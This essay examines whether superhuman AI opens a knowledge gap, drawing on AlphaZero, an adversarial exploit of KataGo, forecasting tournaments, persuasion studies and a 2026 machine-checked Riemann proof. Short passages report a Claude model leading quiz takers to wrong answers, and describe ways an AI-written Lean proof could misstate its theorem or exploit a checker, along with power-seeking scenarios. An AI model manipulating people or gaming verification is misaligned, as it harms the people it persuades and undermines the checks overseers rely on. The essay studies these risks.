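If a superhuman program knows things that people don't, people might be able to learn from it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero. They treated a chess concept as a direction in the program's internal numbers, and looked for directions associated with the plans it chose. They kept the concepts that another AI could learn from examples and that AlphaZero's games expressed better than human games did. Then they made puzzles from positions in which each concept mattered.

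Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2,700, first tried to solve a set of these puzzles. They then studied AlphaZero's main line of play for each one and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

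In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated it. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, which made it possible to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the square it would retreat to, which seems to save a move. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called its bishop move clever and explained why it worked.

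Each grandmaster in the study attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so these percentages mean that the group went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. No comparison group tried both sets without seeing AlphaZero's analysis, so the improvement may have come from an easier second set, or from players learning to expect strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues had also filtered out the concepts that another AI could not learn. Their result shows that people can learn some of what AlphaZero knows, but not how much of the rest they could learn.

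Professional Go players seem to have learned from machines without any special teaching method. In a 2023 paper, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a modern Go program to judge the quality of 5.8 million moves that professionals had played since 1950. Quality improved markedly after AlphaGo's victories, and players more often made moves that nobody had played before in the same position. Some of this change may come from memorised openings. Despite this improvement, the professionals remained far below the best programs.

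Superhuman Go programs can also have weaknesses that a much weaker player can exploit. In work from 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an AI to find flaws in KataGo, one of the strongest programs. The AI won more than 97% of its games by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. An amateur would see this danger at once, but KataGo did not detect it until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat a top program in 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help during play. Researchers tested three defences in 2024, and newly trained attackers defeated them all. These results are too old to show whether the programs of late 2026 have the same weakness.

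### A prediction about open-ended tasks

Chess and Go have fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that this makes the games a poor guide to most of what people do. They think that machines dominate chess because humans calculate too slowly, and that fast calculation matters in few other areas. In many important tasks, they say, most of the remaining error comes from chance, and skilled people already perform close to the best possible level.

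They made two falsifiable predictions. The first was that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. The second was that AI would not meaningfully outperform them at persuading people to act against their own interests. They admitted that the predictions needed to be more precise, because it was unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as impatience.

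### Forecasting tournaments in 2026

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that the best AI model scored 0.101 on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081.

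By July 2026 that lead had nearly disappeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several AI systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, combines the forecasts of several models and has another model review the reasoning. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

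Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the comparison. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. The human forecasts dated from 2024, and the Institute itself warns that extrapolating from them becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone, although forecasters usually do better in teams. The AI systems could see market prices, which they might have copied. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

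*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyzes ForecastBench results up to August 11. By then, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had done worse than the market price they were given. None had reliably beaten it, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. The two that came closest were an AI system from Cassi and the superforecasters' median forecast. The best AI and the best humans may therefore be equally accurate because neither can add much to the information already in the market price.

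Tournaments run by Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoid the problem of an outdated human baseline because people and bots forecast the same future events in the same season. The spring 2026 round had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. A negative score means the humans won.

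| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

On this logarithmic scale, a score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −0.3 means a difference of a fraction of one percent. Wilson gives a *p*-value of 0.935 for the summer result, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way. This rules out a gap as large as those of 2025, but not a modest lead for either side. The best individual humans were still ahead, with four of the ten professionals beating every bot. People took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

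Other evidence from 2026 is more favorable to AI but less reliable. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, with the Metaculus Cup still under way, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people, and now thinks they are close. In July, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) relayed a founder's story that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. If that came from better forecasts, the market's prices were well short of the ceiling on accuracy. But people with spectacular gains are more likely to talk about them, so a few such stories are weak evidence of how AI traders do in general.

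Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far. AI has caught up with trained humans but has not clearly passed them. Their prediction was also about humans with tools, and many forecasters now use AI. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate.

It is less clear whether their explanation is right. The bots gained almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, then only one more by the summer. A ceiling just above the best humans would slow progress like that, but the last change is too small to distinguish from chance. If the bots are clearly ahead after a few more seasons, the ceiling is higher than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

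Forecasting also includes conditional questions, such as how a law would change the crime rate. Answering them requires comparing the future with the law to the future without it, and only one of these will happen. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions about a year earlier, and that the experts he consulted in November thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters. People have never had much feedback on such questions either. AI could have more room to pull ahead on them than on election results, or both people and AI could be close to guessing.

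### Persuasion when the listener has something to lose

Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction is about persuading people to act against their self-interest. They point out that listeners in many persuasion tests have nothing to lose, because researchers only ask whether they believe a claim at the end of a conversation. In other tests listeners give up something small, such as a £20 bonus that they donate to charity, which people often do voluntarily. Success in either kind of test is weak evidence that AI could talk an employee into handing over a password.

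In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, more than 1,200 people took part in an online quiz. Quiz takers earned a bonus for accuracy, while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer by chat. Some persuaders were people with a financial incentive to succeed, and the others were a Claude model. Quiz takers went along with the model about eight percentage points more often than with the human persuaders. The model was also better at leading them to wrong answers, which reduced their earnings.

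This is evidence against the prediction, but not enough to refute it. The listeners thought they were getting help with a quiz and didn't know they were acting against their interests. The stakes were small, and the human persuaders were ordinary participants, whereas the prediction was about trained persuaders. An experienced salesperson or fraudster might have matched the model.

A much larger study suggests that AI persuasion had not reached its ceiling by 2025. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27%. The methods that increased persuasion most also tended to make the models less accurate. But changing someone's political opinion is far easier than getting them to harm themselves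 or their employer, where the ceiling may be much lower. Listeners can leave the conversation, or refuse to act on an argument even when they have no answer to it.

### Where ceilings come from

Some of the error in a forecast is beyond the reach of any intelligence. Suppose that the best possible use of the available information gives an event a probability *p*, and a forecaster says *q*. The forecaster's expected Brier score is

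*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Only the second part depends on skill. If *p* is 0.7, a forecaster who says 70% expects a score of 0.21, and one who says 60% expects 0.22. A superintelligence that said exactly 70% would therefore beat the second forecaster by only 0.01. Reducing the first part requires more information.

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially, which limits the benefit of more information. Suppose the errors double every two days, and a forecast becomes useless once they have grown a thousandfold. The forecast would then last about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Instruments a thousand times more precise would add only another 20 days. A better mind could make fuller use of the measurements, but the remaining error would still grow exponentially.

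Much of the information that forecasters of human affairs lack is hidden or doesn't exist yet. An election may depend on people who haven't decided whether to vote, and a war on what one leader privately intends. The limit this puts on accuracy can change, though. An AI that could read millions of private messages would have more information than any human forecaster, and one that could influence the outcome wouldn't need to predict it as accurately.

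Even if there is little room to beat the best humans on any one decision, small advantages can add up to a large gap in power. A trader with a 52% chance of winning each of 10,000 independent, even-money bets would, on average, win 400 more than they lost. Luck typically moves that margin by about 100 either way, so the trader would almost certainly finish ahead, even though the advantage would be almost impossible to notice on any single bet. A company or an army that made thousands of decisions slightly better than its rivals could build up a similar advantage, as long as no single failure ruined it first.

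AI could probably outdo people by the most in tasks where the solver already has the necessary facts and the difficulty is finding the answer among an enormous number of possibilities. Programming is often like this, as is searching software for security flaws. Designing a drug or an engine is partly like this, but someone still has to test whether the design works. In mathematics, chance and missing data set no limit, because a proof depends only on its assumptions and the rules of logic. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that only a few real-world tasks allow AI to outdo people as it does in chess, but a few could be enough for a large gap in power if they included breaking into computers or designing weapons.

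## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis: a result no human yet understands

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been an open problem for 167 years. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and mathematicians used computers to confirm it within a day. But Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, remarked that nobody yet knew why the theorem was true. If people could never understand why, but AI did, this would be the first real example of a gap in understanding between people and machines.

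### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow, but they appear irregularly. A smooth formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates how many primes lie below a given number. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the formula overshoots by about 130. The Riemann hypothesis limits how large such errors can get.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann found that the errors depend on the zeta function, which for any number *s* greater than 1 is the sum

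ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have two coordinates and so fill a plane. At certain points in the plane the function equals zero, and each zero adds a wave to the errors in the prime count. The further right a zero lies, the faster its wave grows. The hypothesis is that every zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lies on the vertical line whose first coordinate is 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). If they do, the errors are as small as they can be.

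In 1976, Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis holds, the formula's error in counting the primes below *x* is less than √*x* × ln *x* ÷ 8π for any *x* above 2,657. This limit is about 550 when *x* is a million. When *x* is a trillion, it is about 1.1 million, and there are 37.6 billion primes to count. Computers had found more than ten trillion zeros on the line before 2026, but no number of examples could rule out an exception further up.

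### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis for simpler number systems long ago. One method, by Sergei Stepanov, limits how many solutions an equation can have. He constructed a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, so the equation has at most 100 solutions. But if each solution is a tenfold zero, as 3 is for (*x* − 3)¹⁰, the equation has at most ten. Producing repeated zeros normally involves derivatives, and it is hard to find anything like a derivative for whole numbers.

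Alpöge writes that he had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the corresponding real problem. He and Claude then looked to chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, for a substitute for repeated zeros. Claude suggested that for a sum over the primes up to *X*, the chain should have √*X* links, or a thousand links for the primes below a million. Alpöge expected this detail to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

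The work took about six weeks, from an OpenAI result on October 6 to the full proof on November 16, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. By the end, Alpöge could no longer keep up. He admits he has little mastery of some of the mathematics the argument needed. In the areas where Claude was the expert, he was paraphrasing a machine-written summary that he warned "might make zero sense".

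Other specialists could not follow his outline either. One wrote to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, that it "reads like it was written by an insane person". But according to the column, the result seemed to have required Alpöge's expertise. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore weaker evidence of what AI can do alone, although it is harder mathematics than most of those results.

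The proof looks like a jump in ability. In May, Castelvecchi (2026) found in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that AI systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature. In July, Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to bridge gaps in an argument with plausible filler. Just before the announcement, Metaculus forecasters expected the hypothesis to remain open until about 2035.

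But their surprise is a poor measure of how suddenly the ability arrived. That summer, Anthropic had already asked Claude to prove the hypothesis, and Claude had failed but produced a new result about the zeros of the zeta function. Part of the later success may also have come from better checking rather than deeper thought. An AI that writes its proof in a form a computer can check has to replace steps that only sound plausible with steps that work.

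### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge published his proof only in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The author states the theorem in Lean's notation and derives it from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. A small program called the kernel then tests each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. The kernel does this without understanding number theory.

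The proof is 17 million lines long, which is probably more Lean code than people had ever written (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Reading one line every five seconds for eight hours a day, a person would need about eight years to finish it.

A proof that passes the kernel can still mislead people. Its author may have stated a slightly different theorem, or changed a definition so that the theorem becomes trivial, or exploited a bug in the kernel. Buzzard had published a list of four things to check in AI-written Lean proofs on November 12, eight days before Alpöge's announcement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of November 21, explains how volunteers went through his list:

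- **Is the statement right?** Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Alpöge therefore could not have worded it to suit his proof, as Cornelißen (2026), in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*, observes.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled all 175,187 modules and obtained the same file.
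- **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
- **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in different programming languages. Two of the checkers come with their own formal proof, which assumes only set theory, that they can never accept a false theorem.

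The page counts in circulation are less reliable than the line count. In a footnote to his announcement, Alpöge mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which he had decided not to post because nobody could read it. A few days later he admitted that the number was a joke and that he had tried to make the document long, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), which puts the real length at 60,000 pages. Alpöge bets that most of those pages will turn out to be unnecessary.

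Formal proofs are usually longer than ordinary ones, and the ratio of their lengths is called the de Bruijn factor, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science. At 40 lines per page, 60,000 pages come to 2.4 million lines, and the factor here is about seven. Lean therefore accounts for some of the length, but the argument would still be enormous in English.

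On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Mathematicians could read Masullo's draft, but of the two arguments they could trust only the machine's, which they could not read.

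For many purposes, people can use a proof they trust without understanding it. Number theorists had written numerous papers whose results depended on the Riemann hypothesis, and those results are now theorems, whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis is true. A simple checker can therefore let people use the work of a much more capable mind without having to trust that mind. This makes a gap in understanding less likely to lead to a gap in power, but only where people can state exactly what they want, and nobody can define "a safe power grid" as precisely as the Riemann hypothesis.

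### Digesting a proof

Mathematicians speak of digesting a proof when they simplify it, explain it and connect it with what they already know. A mathematician interviewed by Fortune described understanding something as making it "fit in your brain", so that you can regenerate the result from the idea. By that standard, confirming the Riemann proof is only a small first step towards understanding it.

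In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Terence Tao, a leading mathematician who has written widely about AI, compared three AI-assisted results from the same week by how well people understood them. Two of the results show that a smooth fluid flow, as described by standard equations, can break down in a finite time. For the Euler equations, which leave out friction, Alpöge and two colleagues had written a proof that people can read. For the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, the strategy was broadly clear and followed a route that experts had expected, but the paper still needed rewriting. Tao ranked the Riemann proof last because it existed only in Lean.

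All three results relied heavily on AI, and all three have Lean versions, so AI involvement alone does not explain why the Riemann proof is unreadable. Tao expected that understanding it would take some time. He also noted that the proof has a human author who can help, and that on a very early look it seems to draw on the full power of the Langlands program, a large body of work connecting number theory with symmetry. If so, experts will recognize many of the ideas in the proof, even if they cannot yet see how they fit together.

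A badly written argument can be clarified quickly, as a separate result shows. Alpöge had announced that result in a paper of nearly 100 pages, written with Claude, that the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid called "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". By the time Quanta Magazine reported on it, Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago had written a note that streamlined and clarified the argument. Humans could understand the ideas from the start, but the paper was also short enough for a specialist to work through alone, which no one can do with 60,000 pages.

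The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think a problem remains unsolved until people understand its proof. In *After Math* (2026), they distinguish logical proof, which a machine can check, from intelligible proof, which gives people ideas they can share and use. Until recently, mathematicians seldom got one without the other, because nobody could construct an enormous correct argument without first grasping its main ideas. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one.

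They wrote this in September about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which at least came with a manuscript. Their description fits the Riemann proof better, because the Lean code establishes that the hypothesis is true without giving anyone the idea behind it. Whether to call this a solution is partly a choice of words, and it is enough for someone who only wanted to know if the hypothesis was true. But for the question of a gap in understanding, they have identified the right thing to look for.

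Answers that people don't yet understand might also slow later progress. Tao (2026) used the Navier–Stokes problem as an example in September, before OpenAI announced its result. Engineers already model fluids well, so an answer would have little direct practical use. Its value lies mainly in the methods people develop while working towards it. Tao worried that an AI-generated answer could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. If that happened often, people might understand less mathematics than they otherwise would, even if none of it was beyond them.

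### Two other proofs from 2026

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about points in a plane. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points could be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2*n*. He found grids that exceed any fixed multiple of *n* once *n* is large enough, but conjectured that for every fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs would eventually stay below *n*^(1+δ). The model, after a single prompt, found arrangements that reach *n*^(1+δ) for some fixed δ above zero, as Nature's *AI cracks 80-year-old mathematics challenge* reports.

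Mathematicians understood the unit-distance construction and improved on it within weeks, partly because it was a counterexample, which people can take apart and adjust. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to exclude every possible exception, so it offers no single object to examine. Even so, the unit-distance result is good evidence that an AI can find something people missed for 80 years but can learn quickly once it is found.

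The Unique Games Conjecture is a middle case. It concerns problems such as dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more, unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard is easy. OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture in October 2026, again with a Lean version. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

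A completely new construction takes longer to learn than a clever use of old ones, but people may still be able to understand it, because someone who can say what is new about a proof has already begun to understand it.

### Older proofs that nobody can survey

People proved theorems they could not take in whole long before language models existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries differ. They showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. They then used a computer to show that none could occur in a smallest map that needed five colors, so no such map exists. Neil Robertson and three colleagues cut the list to 633 in the 1990s. As of 2025, nobody had found a version short enough to check by hand.

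Mathematicians understand why this strategy works, but they can't explain why all 633 cases come out as they do. There may be no reason apart from the calculations, in which case a superintelligence would not have one either. It could perhaps hold all 633 cases in mind at once, but it would have no short explanation to give people. If the Riemann proof turns out to be like this, its length will be due to the nature of prime numbers rather than the limits of human minds.

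The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries, takes up more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles by about 100 mathematicians. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete, but one part had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled in 2004 with about 1,200 pages of work. Probably no one has read the whole proof, but each part had an author who understood it and could answer questions.

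That is the main difference from the Riemann proof, large parts of which no person has ever understood. The classification also suggests how people might come to understand it. If 100 specialists divided up 60,000 pages, each would have 600 to read, about the length of a long graduate textbook. The group would then understand every part, though it may be that no member could see why the whole proof worked.

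### Telling a gap from a delay

People have had the proof for only a few weeks, far too short a time to show that they could never understand it. Neither Alpöge nor Aaronson suggests that understanding it is impossible. Alpöge's intuition is that others will simplify it massively, "likely immediately". Aaronson, according to Torres, expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture gives a rough idea of how long experts might need to understand the Riemann proof. He posted it in 2002 and 2003, in three terse papers totaling less than 100 pages. By 2006, separate teams had published detailed accounts, each hundreds of pages long. If experts needed three years to unpack a proof of that length by a human author, then their failure to explain the Riemann proof by 2027 would be weak evidence of a qualitative divide. The evidence would be stronger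 if they still couldn't explain it by 2040, especially as they will have AI to help them read it.

If number theorists could use a readable account of a few hundred pages to reconstruct the argument and adapt it to new problems, that would show that human understanding had only been delayed. If no such account appeared, that would be harder to interpret. There may be no short explanation, as with the four-color theorem, or mathematicians may have moved on because AI kept producing new theorems faster than anyone could explain the old ones.

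It is also unclear whether Claude understands the proof, and the proof is evidence of a divide only if it does. Claude made suggestions that impressed an expert, but the same expert expects most of the written version to prove unnecessary. According to Alpöge, its first theorem opened by observing that a number other than 1/2 must be either greater or less than 1/2. That does not read like the work of a mind with a simple idea that it cannot explain to slower ones. Claude may understand many individual steps well but the whole no better than anyone else does. If so, no human or machine currently understands the proof.

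The evidence of a gap would be stronger if models kept extending the proof's method to new problems and could predict where it would fail, while the best number theorists could do neither after ten years of studying the clearest explanations the models could write. Grandmasters learned some concepts from AlphaZero by studying its moves. Mathematicians will probably try much harder than the grandmasters did, because people have wanted to understand this theorem for a century and a half, and chess has no equivalent.

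### Whether AI can form concepts that people lack

People could fail to understand a proof because it is too long, or because it depends on a concept they cannot form. Dividing a long proof among many readers can help with its length, but not if they all lack the same concept. Two recent hypotheses differ on whether AI could ever have a concept that people cannot form.

The AI researcher Alexander Lerchner argues that an "abstraction barrier" prevents an AI trained on human ideas from forming new ones. If he is right, AI may get much further with human concepts than people do, but every step will use ideas that people already have. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests instead that models may rely on distinctions that no human concept fits.

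Much of the mathematics of 2026 is compatible with Lerchner's barrier. The mathematician Tim Gowers observed that the unit-distance disproof used some highly non-trivial human mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Stepanov's method and theta lifts are human inventions, and Alpöge chose the direction.

Other results are harder to reconcile with the barrier. Moshkovitz called the construction in the Unique Games proof completely new. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reports that the Fields medalist James Maynard thought Claude's August result on the zeros seemed to contain a genuinely new idea. A defender of the barrier could answer that a new construction only rearranges old concepts, but nearly every human concept began that way too. Mathematicians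 built complex numbers from pairs of real numbers, and nobody concludes that they had no new idea. If anything new counts as rearrangement when a machine produces it, no evidence could refute the claim that the barrier exists.

So the strong form of the barrier is probably wrong, at least in mathematics. That does little to support *Xeno-Interpretability*. Experts' failure to follow Alpöge's outline is weak evidence of alien concepts, because a tired human wrote it about mathematics he had not mastered. Experts also struggled with his 100-page paper because of how it was written.

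The Lean code depends directly only on Mathlib, so anyone can trace each definition in it back to ones that people wrote. This is only weak evidence against alien concepts, because a concept can be easy to define in human terms and still be very hard to find, or to use with any feeling for what it does. Anyone who can multiply could define a prime number, for example, but could still go a lifetime without thinking of it or seeing what it was good for.

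A finished proof also does not record how the model found it. If Claude chose √*X* links because of some internal distinction that has no human name, the code would show the choice but not the distinction. A proof can show only whether the results make sense to people once they have them, so evidence of such distinctions would have to come from inside the model.

An unfamiliar concept could show up in the code's definitions. A proof of 17 million lines must contain many of its own, and researchers could count how often later steps rely on each. Most of the heavily used ones are probably familiar ideas under machine-made names. If one matched nothing in the literature, specialists could try to learn it. They might name it and be teaching it to students within a few years, in which case Lerchner's barrier would have visibly failed. Or they might find, after years of work, that they could apply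 it only by following its formal rules, while AI systems used it freely to prove new theorems.

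## Language models from 2020 to 2026: do abilities appear suddenly?

Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the summer of 2026, then proved it with Alpöge in November. We can't tell from this one case whether the ability arrived suddenly or developed over years. But researchers have trained many language models like Claude at different sizes and given them the same tests. Nobody has a comparable record for the brains of human ancestors, so language models are the best place to check whether steady growth produces sudden new abilities.

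### Smooth loss, sudden skills

A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law, as developers add parameters, text and computing power. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this version in 2022, for a model with *N* parameters that trains on *D* fragments:

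loss = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

With a billion parameters and 20 billion fragments of text, the loss is 2.58, so the model typically gives the correct fragment a probability of about 8%. Using ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, which takes about a hundred times the computing power, raises that to 12%. Another hundredfold increase in computing power raises it to 15%. Scaling laws like this have predicted progress very well over a limited range, according to Genewein and colleagues, although simple ones sometimes break down.

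This formula has no apparent threshold, but in 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed many abilities that seemed to have one. For example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no arithmetic problems right, but accuracy rose steeply at 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump might come from how researchers score the tests. If a model gets four digits of a five-digit answer right, exact scoring gives it no credit. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the dispute.

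A task with many steps shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each step has the same chance of success, and one mistake makes the whole task fail.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 50-step task | Steps completed before success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 99% | 60% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

Accuracy per step rises by only nine points between the first two rows, but the system goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

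This explains how smooth progress can produce a jump, but the jump is still real, because many tasks are all-or-nothing. Lean's kernel rejects a proof with one invalid step, and a nearly correct password doesn't work. Anyone who needs the proof or the password cares whether it is exactly right, and by that measure the ability does appear suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues did show that people might predict the jump by measuring the accuracy of the steps, much as Fermi's group measured neutrons. That is easy for addition, but nobody knows what the steps of having a good idea are.

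The table also assumes that a system never corrects its mistakes. A system that gets 90% of steps right at first, and corrects nine in ten of its errors before moving on, ends up with 99% of steps right. Learning to check its work could therefore move a system from the first row to the second, even if its first attempts at each step got no better.

### Which abilities jump during training

Some abrupt changes happen inside a model and don't depend on how anyone scores a test. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that Catherine Olsson and colleagues found by following 34 models through training. The change occurred in every model with more than one layer, after about 2.5 to 5 billion fragments of text. Before that, the models were poor at using the earlier part of a passage to predict what came next.

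The change coincides with the formation of "induction heads", which continue a pattern by copying. If a text has mentioned Levent Alpöge and the word "Levent" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier mention and predicts "Alpöge". The mechanism has two parts, in successive layers. The first labels each fragment of text with the fragment before it, and the second searches those labels for the current fragment. Neither part is much use alone, which probably explains why the ability appears abruptly and why models with one layer never develop it. The same mechanism lets a model continue ABAB, the sequence that Cantlon and Piantadosi used to argue that a little more memory could have transformed human thought.

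*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports similar discontinuities in miniature models, so they don't require a large model. Loss seems to predict new abilities better than size does. According to the review, a model does no better than chance on a difficult task until its loss falls below a critical value for that task.

The jumps are therefore only partly predictable. Developers can use a scaling law to estimate their next model's loss, but they usually learn a task's critical value only after some model has passed it. A model that scores at chance could be just short of that value or nowhere near it. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues partly solved this problem by giving smaller models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and using the results to predict when it would appear without that training. This worked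 for models with up to four times the computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so the method might give a year's warning, though only for tasks that someone has thought to test.

Some of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that researchers also call an ability emergent when developers didn't train for it, even if it improved gradually. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reserves the term for improvements that nobody could have predicted by extending a scaling law. On that definition, an ability stops being emergent once someone finds a better way to forecast it, even though the model hasn't changed.

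### How long a task AI can finish

Loss is hard to relate to anything people want done. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, proposed a more practical measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). It timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then found the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. An AI with a "time horizon" of two hours succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The AI usually finishes them faster.

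METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these estimates. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | Time horizon in minutes | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

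METR found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, which is about 3.6-fold growth a year. Since 2023 it had doubled every 131 days, or about sevenfold growth a year. Before METR revised its set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, so the apparent speed depends partly on the choice of tasks.

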